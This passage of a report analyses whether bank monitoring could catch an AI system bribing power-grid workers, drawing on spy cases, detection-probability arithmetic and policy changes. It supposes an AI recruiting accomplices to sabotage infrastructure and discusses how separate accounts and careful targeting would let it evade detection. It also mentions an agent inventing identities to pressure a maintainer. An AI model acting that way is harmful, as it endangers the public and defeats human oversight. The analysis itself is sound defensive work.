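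The supply of workers on RentAHuman seems much larger than the demand. Becher wrote in March, in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026), that the site connected hundreds of thousands of people with AI agents. A reporter who tried it for Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing. Registering evidently doesn't guarantee work, so the number of registered workers is a poor estimate of how many people an AI system has paid.

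The Decoder reports that the site pays in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows that of an ordinary currency such as the dollar. This matters more to a worker's bank than the number of users, because if such payments become common, many honest people will receive money from digital currency exchanges for legitimate tasks, and such money will be a weaker sign of wrongdoing. Such income is presumably still rare among substation technicians.

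None of these examples involves a bribe. Hiring someone to fetch beer requires only a job post and a small budget, while bribing an engineer also requires finding the right person, winning their trust and persuading them to risk prison. But the examples show that paying people is no longer the difficult part for an agent once its owner has given it a means of payment.

Cash avoids most electronic records, but an AI system would need a courier to carry it, and the courier would be one more person who might reveal the payment. Cash was awkward even for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. After 1989 it left money for Ames in hidden places around Washington. He complained that these limited how much he could receive at once, and estimated that one of them could hold up to $100,000. The KGB once warned him that a payment might be late because of its diplomatic bag schedule. Ames also collected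 cash in person in Bogotá and Caracas, which required foreign travel that he should have reported to the CIA.

The technician's bank often cannot see these weaknesses on the payer's side. If a company sends the $8,000, the company's bank may know that the company has no customers, but the technician's bank sees only a name and an amount. The company's bank does not know that the recipient can open a substation. Each bank has part of the evidence, and neither part may look suspicious enough to report.

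### How known cases came to light

The following cases show which of these features mattered in practice. They include a false alarm and a refused offer because a watcher has to deal with those too.

| Case | Sum | Duration | How it came to light | Did a bank report come first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames, CIA | About $2.5 million | 1985–1994 | The CIA lost its sources, and a colleague reported his spending | Yes, on cash deposits, but nobody looked at the records until after the colleague's tip |
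| Innocent CIA employee | Spouse's inheritance, amount not given | Investigation of about a year | A colleague reported the spending | None mentioned |
| Wenheng Zhao, US Navy | $14,866 in 14 payments | August 2021 to at least May 2023 | Not stated at sentencing | Not stated |
| Jinchao Wei, US Navy | More than $12,000 | 18 months | Not stated at sentencing | Not stated |
| Tesla employee | Offer only | No payments | The employee reported the offer | No, since there was no payment |
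| September 11 hijackers | About $300,000 in US accounts | Until the attacks in 2001 | The attacks | No |

We do not know that a bank report started the investigation in any of these cases, though one may have in the two Navy cases. Zhao pleaded guilty in October 2023, and the IRS (2024) also published the announcement of his sentence, listing its criminal division as the contact. This suggests that financial investigators worked on the case, but they may have joined after someone else identified him.

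Wei told a friend in February 2022 that what he was doing was "quite obviously" espionage, so at least one other person had reason to worry a year and a half before police arrested him in August 2023, as he arrived for work on his ship. He was sentenced to more than 16 years in prison for spying that earned him about $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

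Ames's case is the most instructive because the Senate committee reconstructed what the authorities knew and when. He was in debt and going through a divorce when he offered information to the KGB in April 1985, and he received his first $50,000 in cash on 17 May. On 13 June he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the most important CIA and FBI sources. The KGB executed several of the people he betrayed.

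Ames made his most damaging disclosure 27 days after he was first paid. Under today's rules, a bank that became suspicious on the day of that first payment would still have had three days left to file its report. Ames took money for almost nine years, so there were plenty of later chances to catch him, but catching him later could not have saved the people he had named in June.

The banks did report some of Ames's cash transactions. In November 1989 a colleague told the CIA that Ames had seemed short of money before his posting to Rome and now seemed rich. Ames had just bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage. A CIA investigator asked for records of his cash transactions, and in January 1990 the Treasury reported three: a deposit of $13,000 in 1985, one of $15,000 in 1986 and an exchange of Italian lira worth $22,107 after he returned from Rome.

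The oldest record had existed for about four years before anyone asked for it. If the CIA had routinely searched for its officers' names in 1986, it would have found a $13,000 cash deposit by a man who had known debts and access to the lost operations. It would presumably also have found innocent deposits, such as those by colleagues who had sold a car. Ames kept many of his other cash deposits below the reporting threshold, so the three records covered only about $50,000 of the money he received.

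The tip and the Treasury's reply should have been enough to start a serious investigation, but the investigator left for a two-month training course and nobody took over his work. When he returned, his superiors sent him abroad to pursue other leads. In December 1990 he finally asked the CIA's Office of Security to re-examine Ames, listing the three transactions, the house and a Jaguar worth about $49,000. The office checked Ames's credit union and found a $25,000 car loan, which made the Jaguar look less suspicious. It did not ask any other bank for records because its officials did not know the law allowed them to.

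Several colleagues then told investigators that Ames lived far beyond his salary. The security officer who reviewed their statements saw no sign of espionage in them. Ames also passed a polygraph test in April 1991. The examiner asked whether he was concealing financial difficulties. That question is useful for finding people who might be tempted by a bribe, but it is poorly suited to finding someone who has already taken one. One examiner noted that he was not completely convinced "because of the money situation".

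Ames told people that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá made limited inquiries and reported that the family was well known and financially stable, which seemed to confirm the story. The CIA suspended its inquiry into Ames that autumn. Three years earlier, a wealthy spouse really had explained a colleague's spending. The two cases looked alike from outside, and the only investigator assigned to the lost operations had spent much of a year on the innocent one.

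Bank records eventually linked Ames's wealth to his Soviet contacts, which the tip and the polygraph had not done. In 1992 the CIA used its legal powers to demand records from his banks and credit card companies. They showed charges of up to $30,000 a month, about $1 million in wire transfers and more than $500,000 in cash deposits. Investigators compared the deposits with a list of his official meetings with a Soviet diplomat and found that many closely followed a meeting. Before they found this pattern, family money or even emerald smuggling could have explained his wealth. The FBI opened a full investigation in 1993 and arrested him in February 1994.

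The deposits became convincing evidence when investigators could compare them with the dates of his meetings, which a bank would not have had. A power company has similar information in its door and maintenance records, but it has no right to demand a worker's bank statements as the CIA could. The same comparison would require the worker to provide the statements or an investigator with legal powers to combine the two sets of records.

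An employer's ability to act without proof helps only if the employer is willing to use it. After the tip about Ames, nobody limited his access. In October 1990, almost a year later, he moved to the CIA's Counterintelligence Center, where he could see data on nearly every double agent the United States controlled. His new superiors knew of the doubts about him but thought they could manage the risk.

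### What studies of spies can and cannot show

One case, however detailed, may be unusual. Herbig also recorded how the authorities detected the spies in her study. She counted methods and not people, because several methods may have contributed to one case. Adding up her three periods gives this breakdown:

| Method of detection | Times mentioned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 83 | 32% |
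| Tip | 71 | 28% |
| Confession | 24 | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 19 | 7% |
| Offer to sell information | 18 | 7% |
| Other | 43 | 17% |
| All | 258 | 100% |

Herbig does not list financial analysis separately. She includes it under "other", along with searches, internet monitoring, suspicious polygraph results and several more methods, and describes it as analysis of a person already under suspicion. So at most one in six mentions could concern money, and the real share must be much lower. Her examples of other methods do not include a bank report that first raised suspicion. This is consistent with the Ames case and with the IRS's figures, in which bank reports support many more cases than they start.

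Tips slightly outnumbered surveillance among spies who began before 1990 (47 mentions to 45) and were the second most common detection method among those who began later. People close to a spy can see things that a bank cannot, such as odd questions, unexplained visits or a sudden change of mood. They also notice spending if it is large enough, as Ames's colleagues noticed his house and Jaguar. Zhao's extra $700 a month would not stand out in the same way, so small bribes weaken detection through tips as well as by banks.

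Surveillance, the most common method, would probably work less well against an AI payer. Most of the spies in the study volunteered, and 58 of the 194 whose first step is on record began by contacting a foreign embassy. The FBI watches embassies that are likely to buy secrets. In one case, it saw Jeffries visit the Soviet Military Office, where he had handed over more than 40 pages. FBI agents then posed as Soviet officials, and he asked them for $5,000. He had not yet received any money, so a bank could not have detected a payment.

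An AI system has no embassy for the FBI to watch, and in this scenario it approaches the worker. The closest parallel is the 87 spies whom someone else recruited, 57 of them through a foreign intelligence service. Herbig does not give separate detection figures for this group. Her overall figures probably overstate how often surveillance would expose a technician who received an offer on a phone and could accept it without going anywhere.

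Her data also have large gaps, as she points out. The authorities often withhold how they caught a spy, describe it vaguely or even alter the account to protect their methods. Bank reports are more likely than most evidence to be left out, because SARs are secret. If a SAR had started one of these cases, the public account might well mention only the surveillance that followed, so the absence of bank reports from her list is weaker evidence than it seems.

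The more serious problem is that every source used here leaves out spies who were never caught. We cannot tell whether there were ten or a thousand. If large, carefully handled payments help people avoid detection, the true sums are higher than Herbig's table suggests, but if spies who take very little attract no attention, many of the missing payments are small. Companies may also dismiss corrupt workers quietly to avoid publicity, and some of those cases could have begun with a question from a bank.

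The missing cases also make it hard to interpret a trend that Herbig calls heartening. Among spies who began before 1980, 37 percent lasted five years or more, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1990. Her data end in 2015, so someone who started in 2012 could not yet have lasted five years, and a spy who started in 1995 and was still active and undetected would not appear at all. Detection may have become faster, but the same decline could appear if the longest-lasting recent spies had not been found yet.

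## Calculating the chance of detection and the number of false alarms

To get a detection probability for the $8,000 payment to the substation technician, multiply the chances that it passes each stage of the process:

detection probability = chance that the bank monitors the payment × chance of an alert if it does × chance of a report if there is an alert × chance that someone acts if there is a report

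Security engineers use the same method for fences and guards. *EASI Model*, a textbook appendix on protecting sites against theft and sabotage, combines the probability that a sensor detects an intruder with the probability that the alarm reaches the guards.

All four inputs below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for bribes.

| Stage | Illustrative value | Nearest published figure |
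|---|---|---|
| The bank monitors the payment | 0.9 | TD Bank monitored 8% of its transactions |
| The software raises an alert | 0.1 | None |
| A reviewer files a suspicious activity report (SAR) | 0.3 | 4% of alerts, or 42% of cases |
| Someone acts on the SAR | 0.1 | A median of 4% led to follow-up inquiries |

The product is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0027, so the system catches 0.27 percent of such payments, or about one in 370.

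The two published figures for the third stage differ because a case is an alert that has already passed a first review. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) takes the 42 percent from 13 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey. Both figures are averages over mostly honest customers, and reviewers may do better or worse with a real bribe. A value of 0.3 assumes that reviewers are about seven times more likely to report a bribe than an average alert, which is generous.

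If the SAR goes straight to someone who knows that this customer can open a substation, and who acts on nine reports out of ten, the last input rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the chance of detection rises to 2.4 percent. Under US secrecy rules, this person would have to be a government official. Acting on every report would raise the chance only to 2.7 percent, which is the share of payments that lead to a report.

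A response may also come too late, so *EASI Model* includes the chance that the guards still have time to respond after the alarm. If one response in four came before the sabotage (again an illustrative figure), the chance of preventing it would be 0.07 percent with ordinary handling of the SAR and 0.6 percent with the direct route.

### Repeated payments

A worker who takes money every month gives the bank more chances. If *p* is the probability of detecting one payment, and each payment is a fresh and independent chance, the probability of detecting at least one of *n* payments is:

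1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Over twelve payments, 0.27 percent becomes about 3 percent, and 2.4 percent becomes about 26 percent.

The second figure overstates the chance of detection because the payments are not independent. They arrive in the same account from a similar source, and the same software screens them. If the bank has no rule that fits the first payment, it probably has none that fits the other eleven. A reviewer who accepted in January that the technician was selling motorcycle parts will probably accept it again in February.

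The table shows how much the results depend on which stages give each payment a fresh chance and which have the same outcome all year. Every row starts from the same chance of detecting a single payment.

| Stages that give each payment a fresh chance | Ordinary handling, twelve payments | Direct route, twelve payments |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.2% | 26% |
| Report and action only | 2.8% | 8.8% |
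| Action only | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| None | 0.27% | 2.4% |

With the direct route, most of the benefit of repeated payments disappears if the software either always or never detects this kind of payment. It then alerts on only 9 percent of workers (0.9 × 0.1), and more payments cannot raise detection above that.

Lie detector tests have the same weakness. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), even three polygraph tests during the 15 years Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI would probably not have caught him before he had done considerable damage.

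Repetition can also help detection in ways the formula leaves out, because several small deposits may form a suspicious pattern or together exceed the reporting threshold. Once a bank has filed a SAR, it must file a continuing report every 90 days while the activity lasts. About 15 percent of the SARs filed in 2019 were continuing reports. A technician paid monthly for a year might appear in four reports, which gives officials more than one chance to notice. But a monthly deposit can also become part of what the software treats as normal for the account.

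### The base rate and precision

So far the calculation has covered only corrupted workers. A monitor also flags honest ones, and there are far more of those. Precision, the share of flagged workers who are truly corrupt, is:

precision = *bd* ÷ (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of workers who are corrupted), *d* is the probability of detecting a corrupted worker, and *f* is the false alarm rate (the share of innocent workers who are flagged).

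As an illustration, suppose 10 of 100,000 workers are corrupted, and the monitor detects 30 percent of the corrupted workers and flags 1 percent of the innocent ones. The 30 percent detection rate is higher than the most favourable result for twelve payments.

| | Corrupt | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 1,000 | 1,003 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 98,990 | 98,997 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

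Precision is 3 ÷ 1,003, or 0.3 percent. Investigators would have to look at more than 300 people for each bribe-taker they found, and they would still miss seven of the ten.

A workforce of this size is realistic. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy has nearly 121,000 cleared employees under continuous checks. The base rate is a guess and may be too high. When the National Research Council was writing, the FBI had caught one major spy among the perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. With one corrupted worker instead of ten, precision would fall to 0.03 percent.

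The Council did a similar calculation for polygraph tests, assuming a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be in practice. If 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed the test would be innocent. The Council concluded that the base rate matters more than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it, and that the result holds for any test of similar accuracy. The same arithmetic applies to bank monitoring, although it is a very different test.

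Computer security researchers have struggled with this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system, contrary to earlier thinking. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained and that the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate must be.

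By the formula, if half of the flagged workers are to be corrupt, the monitor can flag only three innocent people among the 100,000 workers. That is a false alarm rate of 0.003 percent, more than 300 times lower than the 1 percent in the example. Many more than three honest workers in 100,000 will sell a car or inherit money each year, so a monitor that checks only bank payments is very unlikely to achieve that rate.

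### Investigator hours and a second check

The time needed to review 1,003 flagged workers depends on how closely reviewers examine each one. FinCEN estimates that a bank needs 20 minutes to review a case and, if it decides not to file, another 25 minutes to document why. At 45 minutes each, reviewing the 1,003 workers would take about 750 hours, less than half a year's work for one person.

Banks consider FinCEN's estimates far too low. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) surveyed 15 large banks and arrived at 21.41 staff hours per SAR filed, compared with FinCEN's 1.98. Much of the gap arises because the institute divided all the hours of the banks' SAR staff by the number of SARs, including time spent on alerts that did not lead to a SAR, while FinCEN left out the first review of alerts for lack of data. If banks still handle about 25 alerts for each SAR, as they did in 2017, then 21.41 hours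 per SAR is about 51 minutes per alert.

A quick review is therefore feasible, but someone who spends 45 minutes on bank records has no good way to tell a bribe from the sale of a motorcycle. A proper investigation would include conducting interviews, checking door records and tracing the source of the money. At an illustrative 40 hours per person, investigating the 1,003 workers would take about 40,000 hours, or a year's work for 22 investigators at 1,800 hours each. That is more than 13,000 hours for each corrupted worker found.

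The US government already has this problem with continuous vetting, its system of automated checks on the records of people it has cleared for sensitive work. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It classed 92 percent as low risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000 alerts, as high risk.

The number of alerts awaiting a full follow-up is growing elsewhere in the government. At the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most government background checks, it rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) warns that the growing backlog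 could slow background investigations generally. Judging by Jamison's figures, the agency's service covers roughly 3.8 million people, so about 0.7 percent of them were waiting for a follow-up. That is close to the 1 percent in the example, although many of these alerts may concern real problems unrelated to bribery.

The delays also harm innocent people. A security director at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases and in practice suspended the officers involved, sometimes for years.

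A second check can reduce the number of full investigations. Suppose it flags 80 percent of corrupted workers and 5 percent of innocent ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the bank monitor's. The power company can investigate only the workers flagged by both checks, or everyone flagged by at least one.

| Whom the company investigates | Corrupted workers found, out of 10 | Innocent workers investigated | Precision |
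|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the bank monitor alone | 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Flagged by both checks | 2.4 | 50 | 4.6% |
| Flagged by either check | 8.6 | 5,950 | 0.14% |

Investigating only people flagged by both checks cuts the work from 40,000 hours to about 2,900, if the second check takes 45 minutes per person. It also lowers detection from 30 to 24 percent, because the second check clears some guilty people. Investigating everyone flagged by either check finds most of the corrupted workers but produces nearly six times as many false alarms as the bank monitor alone. It also requires running the second check on all 100,000 workers.

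These gains depend on the second check using different evidence. If a second reviewer looks at the same bank statement, an honest worker with an odd deposit will look odd again. If half of the wrongly flagged workers failed the second check for this reason, 500 would remain and precision would be only about 0.5 percent. Door and maintenance records are more promising because selling a motorcycle does not change which gates a technician opens. But nobody has published how often such records would flag honest technicians, so the 5 percent is a guess.

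Another option is to wait for more signals before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses such waiting-time policies for computer systems, where responding to every alarm is expensive because hackers are rare among users. Waiting makes more sense with a technician who sells passwords every month than with one who will open a gate next week.

### How many workers the AI system needs

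An attack on infrastructure may need help from several people, for instance one to open a gate and another to ignore an alarm. If each of *k* workers has an independent probability *q* of being caught in time, the probability that nobody is caught is:

(1 − *q*)^*k*

With five workers and a 10 percent chance of catching each, the AI system escapes detection 59 percent of the time. If the chance of catching each is 0.2 percent, it escapes 99 percent of the time. Needing more accomplices is a serious handicap for the AI system only if the chance of catching each one is substantial.

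The detections are again unlikely to be independent. If the AI system pays all five workers in the same way, the banks may notice all of the payments or none. In the extreme case, a 10 percent chance of detecting the payments to each worker is also a 10 percent chance of detecting any payment at all, so the AI system escapes detection 90 percent of the time.

The aftermath of the first detection matters just as much. If the same account paid all five workers, catching one can expose the whole plot, because the account's records lead to the other four. The others may also be found if the workers know one another and talk, or if the power company rechecks everyone with similar access. None of this happens if each payment came from a different account, the workers have never met and the employer quietly fires the one it caught as an ordinary thief. An AI system could arrange such separation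 with fairly little effort. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the agent invented several identities to pressure a single maintainer.

The next table gives the probability that the plot survives when the AI system pays five workers and each has an independent 10 percent chance of being caught.

| Workers the plot needs | One detection exposes everyone | A detection removes only that worker |
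|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 59% |
| Any three of the five | 59% | 99.1% |
| Any one of the five | 59% | 99.999% |

If the plot needs only one worker and a single detection exposes everyone, paying four spare workers lowers its chance of success from 90 to 59 percent. If a detection exposes only the worker caught, the spares raise the chance from 90 percent to near certainty. The power company therefore benefits a great deal from tracing a bribe to its source, even after it has removed the worker who took it.

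Real cases will fall between the two columns. If each caught worker has a probability *e* of exposing the plot, the plot avoids exposure with probability (1 − *qe*)^*k*. At *e* = 50 percent, a plot with five workers has a 77 percent chance of avoiding exposure.

The AI system also has to find five workers who accept its offer. Suppose one in four accepts, so it must approach 20, and one in ten of the 15 who refuse reports the offer. The chance of at least one report is then 1 − 0.9^15, or 79 percent. These rates are invented, and an AI system that chose its targets well would face fewer refusals. Even so, reports from workers who refuse could easily reveal more plots than bank monitoring does.

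### Which inputs matter most

Doubling any one input doubles the product, so no stage is more important than another in principle, but some inputs could plausibly be further from their assumed values than others. The table starts from 0.27 percent per payment and changes one input at a time, holding the others fixed.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored (0.9) | 0.08, as at TD Bank | 0.02% | 1 | 0.30% |
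| Alert (0.1) | 0.01, a guess | 0.03% | 0.5, a guess | 1.4% |
| Report (0.3) | 0.04, the share of alerts | 0.04% | 0.42, the share of cases | 0.38% |
| Acted on (0.1) | 0.04, the follow-up rate | 0.11% | 0.9, the direct route | 2.4% |

The alert rate has the widest range, a factor of 50, and is the only input with no published figure behind it, so better data on it would improve the estimate the most. The largest gain over the starting value comes from the last stage, where sending SARs to the right person multiplies the chance of detection by nine without any change to the bank's software.

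The system would catch about one payment in 800,000 with all four inputs at their low values, and 19 percent with all four at their high values. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *A Probabilistic Expression for Physical Protection Performance* handles such uncertainty by replacing the single values in the EASI model with probability distributions and running 5,000 trials of an assault on a hypothetical nuclear facility. The same method could be used for bribes, but the output would be no more reliable than the guessed distribution for the alert rate.

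When corruption is rare, precision is roughly *bd* ÷ *f*. Catching all ten corrupted workers instead of three would raise precision only from 0.3 to 1 percent. Still catching three but cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would raise it to 23 percent. The base rate matters just as much, but the power company can change it only by choosing whom to watch, for example by monitoring the few hundred people who can shut down a station instead of the whole workforce. This would raise precision only if corruption is more common among those few hundred.

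UNODC's published interception rate of 0.2 percent can't replace these guesses, because it is a share of money and the formulas use the probability of detecting a payment or a worker. Suppose the AI system pays five workers twelve times each. If 0.2 percent were the independent chance of catching each payment, the chance of catching at least one of the 60 would be 11 percent. If it were the chance of catching each worker, the chance of catching at least one of the five would be 1 percent, and if it were the chance of catching the whole plot, the figure would stay at 0.2 percent. UNODC's data provide no basis for choosing among these readings.

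The interception rate also reflects every step from the first suspicion to the seizure, so using it as an input to the stage formula would count the same losses twice. The rate is close to the 0.27 percent calculated above only by coincidence, since different guesses would have given 0.02 or 2.4 percent.

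## Ways to raise detection and how to test them

An improvement helps catch the $8,000 payment to the technician only if it raises the chance of success at one of the four stages: monitoring, alert, suspicious activity report (SAR) or response. Recent research concentrates on the alert stage, for which there is no published success rate.

### Machine-learning monitoring

A monitoring rule flags activity above a fixed limit, such as $10,000 in deposits within five days. A machine-learning model estimates from past examples how suspicious a payment is, and it can compare customers with their own history, which TD Bank's rules never did. If a model raised the chance of an alert from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the system would catch 0.8 percent of payments to corrupted workers instead of 0.27 percent.

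Few researchers get to test such models on real bank data. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020) did so in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, using transactions from DNB, Norway's largest bank. They trained their model on ordinary payments, on payments with alerts that reviewers had closed, and on cases that the bank had reported to the authorities. The model outperformed the bank's existing system.

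But the model's task was to predict which payments the bank should report, and its labels were the bank's own past reports. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a study of insurance claims, explains that researchers typically train models to predict suspicious activity reports (SARs) because valid labels for actual crime are scarce. It warns that better SAR filing does not necessarily reduce crime.

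On the illustrative values used so far, the bank reported 27 of 1,000 past bribes like the technician's and recorded the other 973 as ordinary payments. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would report only 27 of the next 1,000 bribes, yet the bank's own tests would score it as 100 percent accurate.

The records also contain the opposite mistake. *AMLgentex* (2025), which presents software for generating artificial bank data, points out that reviewers who see many false alarms may report a payment out of caution. A model trained on those reports will flag more honest customers of the same kind. Confirmed reports also arrive months after the event, according to *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), while criminals keep adapting to the controls. An AI system could change the amounts and routes of its payments within a day.

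Artificial data solve the labelling problem, because whoever creates the data knows which payments are criminal. But a test on such data covers only the patterns its designers thought of, such as money that circles through several accounts. Many of these datasets also label every criminal transaction, as *TRACK* (2026) notes, whereas a bank may know only that an account was suspicious. *TRACK* therefore uses only account labels during training.

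Models that average an account's transactions before looking for patterns would be poorly suited to detecting a single bribe. If a technician's account has 500 transactions a year averaging $150, one $8,000 bribe raises the average only to about $166.

Bribes are also much rarer than the crimes in these datasets. In SAML-D, an artificial dataset that the Rwandan study describes, about one transaction in 1,000 is laundering. Suppose that in a year, 10 of 100,000 workers each receive one bribe and every worker has 500 transactions. Then one transaction in five million is a bribe. By the precision formula, a model that performs well on SAML-D could produce almost nothing but false alarms if used to detect bribes.

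Buyers should be cautious about impressive claims. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) repeats another paper's claim that a combination of models kept false positives below 3 percent, compared with more than 95 percent for rule-based systems. The two percentages may measure different things. The 95 percent is probably the share of alerts that are wrong, while the 3 percent could be the share of honest customers the model flags.

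A monitor that flags 3 percent of 100,000 honest workers raises about 3,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten corrupted workers, 99.7 percent of its alerts are wrong, which is worse than the 95 percent it was meant to improve on. Buyers of monitoring software should ask the vendor what each quoted percentage is a share of, and who decided which payments in the test were criminal.

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes running its model in periodic batches behind a bank's ordinary rules, on the grounds that reporting deadlines are long enough that banks don't need real-time detection. That is reasonable for compliance, but a batch run at the end of the month would be too late to stop a technician bribed to leave a gate open next week. If the model examines only payments that the rules have flagged, it can reduce false alarms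 but cannot find a bribe that the rules missed.

Examples from related crimes may help make up for the shortage of confirmed bribes. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* found that adding fraud cases helped its models detect laundering in insurance claims. Confirmed bribes to phone company staff or customs officers might also help a model detect bribes to power workers, though this is speculative.

### Pooling data across banks

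The technician and the company that pays them may use different banks. Pooling the two banks' data gives the software more information for raising an alert and the reviewer more for deciding whether to report it.

In *Project Aurora* (2023), the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, used artificial data to compare banks that monitored only their own customers with banks that monitored jointly at the national and international levels. Joint monitoring detected up to three times as much laundering and cut false alarms by up to 80 percent. However, the experiment concerned laundering networks spread over several banks, where joint monitoring has its greatest advantage. It may help less with a single bribe, which is one transfer between two accounts.

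Pooling would help more if the AI system paid several workers. Suppose a new company sends $8,000 to each of five employees of the same grid operator. The company's bank sees the five payments but not the salaries, and each worker's bank sees one salary and one payment. Pooled data would show the whole pattern, but most of it would disappear if each payment came from a different account.

Existing schemes concentrate on businesses. In April 2024 Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform on which six large banks can share information about customers who show several warning signs. It began with three risks in commercial banking: shell companies, misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation. COSMIC could help expose a shell company that pays bribes, but it was not designed to detect a private customer with one odd deposit. Requiring warning signs protects honest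 customers, but it also means a bank must already have some suspicion before it can share information.

Five Dutch banks tried to do without that requirement. In 2020 they founded Transactie Monitoring Nederland to monitor their business customers' transactions jointly, with codes in place of names. The Dutch data protection authority warned that a bill to give banks wider powers to monitor transactions jointly would lead to mass surveillance. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation of 2024 then restricted such sharing largely to higher-risk customers, and the banks decided to wind the scheme down. A technician with a steady salary would be very unlikely to count as a higher-risk customer, so banks could rarely pool data on one.

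Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act already lets US banks share information voluntarily when they suspect laundering or terrorism. Even so, FATF adopted reports urging better information sharing with the private sector, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a meeting in June.

### Sending reports to someone who knows the worker's job

The largest gain in the earlier calculation came from the last stage. Sending SARs to an official who knows which workers can open a substation raised detection from 0.27 to 2.4 percent. The US government partly does this through continuous vetting, in which staff with security clearances consent to checks for suspicious financial activity and of their criminal records, credit and foreign travel.

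Many people who could damage the power grid have no security clearance. The reliability standard for the North American grid requires operators to check a worker's identity and seven years of criminal history before granting access to the more important control systems, and to repeat the check at least every seven years. It does not require a check of bank records.

A security office for infrastructure workers could compare a list of their names with each day's SARs. The workload would be small. The United States has roughly 265 million adults, so 100,000 workers are about 0.04 percent of them. If each of the 4.8 million SARs filed in a year named one adult, and these workers appeared as often as anyone else, the office would receive about 1,800 reports a year, or seven per working day. At 45 minutes each, a first review would take one person about nine months.

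The true number could be several times higher or lower, because some SARs name many people and others name only companies. Even so, seven reports a day is manageable, unlike FinCEN's 12,870. Nearly all of the seven would still concern honest workers, so the office would need to look for other evidence before acting.

The office would also need a way to act without revealing the SAR. It could ask the power company for the door records of a whole team instead of one person's, or recommend that two people be present whenever anyone opens a particular gate. The two-person rule would protect the substation even if the suspicion proved wrong, and it would not single anyone out.

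The scheme has two serious problems. A list of everyone who can open a substation would be very useful to a briber, and an AI system that stole it would no longer have to search for the right people. The scheme would also subject workers to secret financial checks because of their job. Staff with security clearances have agreed to such checks in return for a sensitive post, but a technician hired ten years ago has not. Keeping the list short, for example by including only those who could shut down a station alone, would reduce both problems.

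### What the US rule changes of 2026 would do

US rules changed considerably in 2026, mostly in ways that reduce the work required of banks and companies.

| Change | Status at the end of November 2026 | What it affects | Likely effect on catching bribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on banks' AML programmes | Proposed | Monitoring, alerts and reports | Mixed |
| End of ownership reporting for US companies | Final, in force since 14 August | Tracing the payer | Harmful |
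| Lower record-keeping threshold for cross-border payments | Withdrawn on 6 November | Tracing the payer | A missed improvement |
| Statement on what banks may tell customers | Issued on 2 September | The reviewer's decision | Slightly helpful, with a risk of warning the worker |

The most important change is FinCEN's April proposal to judge banks' AML programmes by their effectiveness. The proposal defines effectiveness by whether a bank has established and maintains its programme according to the requirements, not by results (FinCEN, 2026). A bank must assess its risks, write procedures, train staff, appoint a compliance officer and arrange independent tests, then follow the programme in practice. It could do all of this without anyone knowing whether it detects 1 percent or 50 percent of illicit payments.

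Once a bank has a properly designed programme, regulators would generally take serious action only over significant or systemic failures to carry it out, and one missed bribe would not count as such a failure. If Takáts is right about over-reporting, this could improve the reports, because a bank with less to fear has less reason to report everything. It could also tempt a bank to save money by neglecting routine work such as monitoring small transfers, as TD Bank did.

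The proposal would also encourage banks to use new software. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the agency's director would consider, when deciding on enforcement action, whether a bank provides highly useful information and uses tools such as artificial intelligence that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, adds that banks would not face extra enforcement risk merely for using such tools responsibly. Such tools could raise the alert rate for bribes, although the proposal's shift of attention towards higher-risk customers would tend to lower it.

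FinCEN could partly correct this through its list of national priorities, which banks would have to review and include in their risk assessments where appropriate. It published the first list in June 2021, and the law requires an update at least every four years. The 2021 list includes corruption and terrorist financing but not payments to people who run infrastructure. Adding these payments would give banks a reason to look for them, although banks would still need to know which customers to check.

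The programme rule is not yet final. Comments closed on 9 June, and a final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026). WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), published on 30 November, still describes it as a proposal, so banks will probably not have to comply before December 2027.

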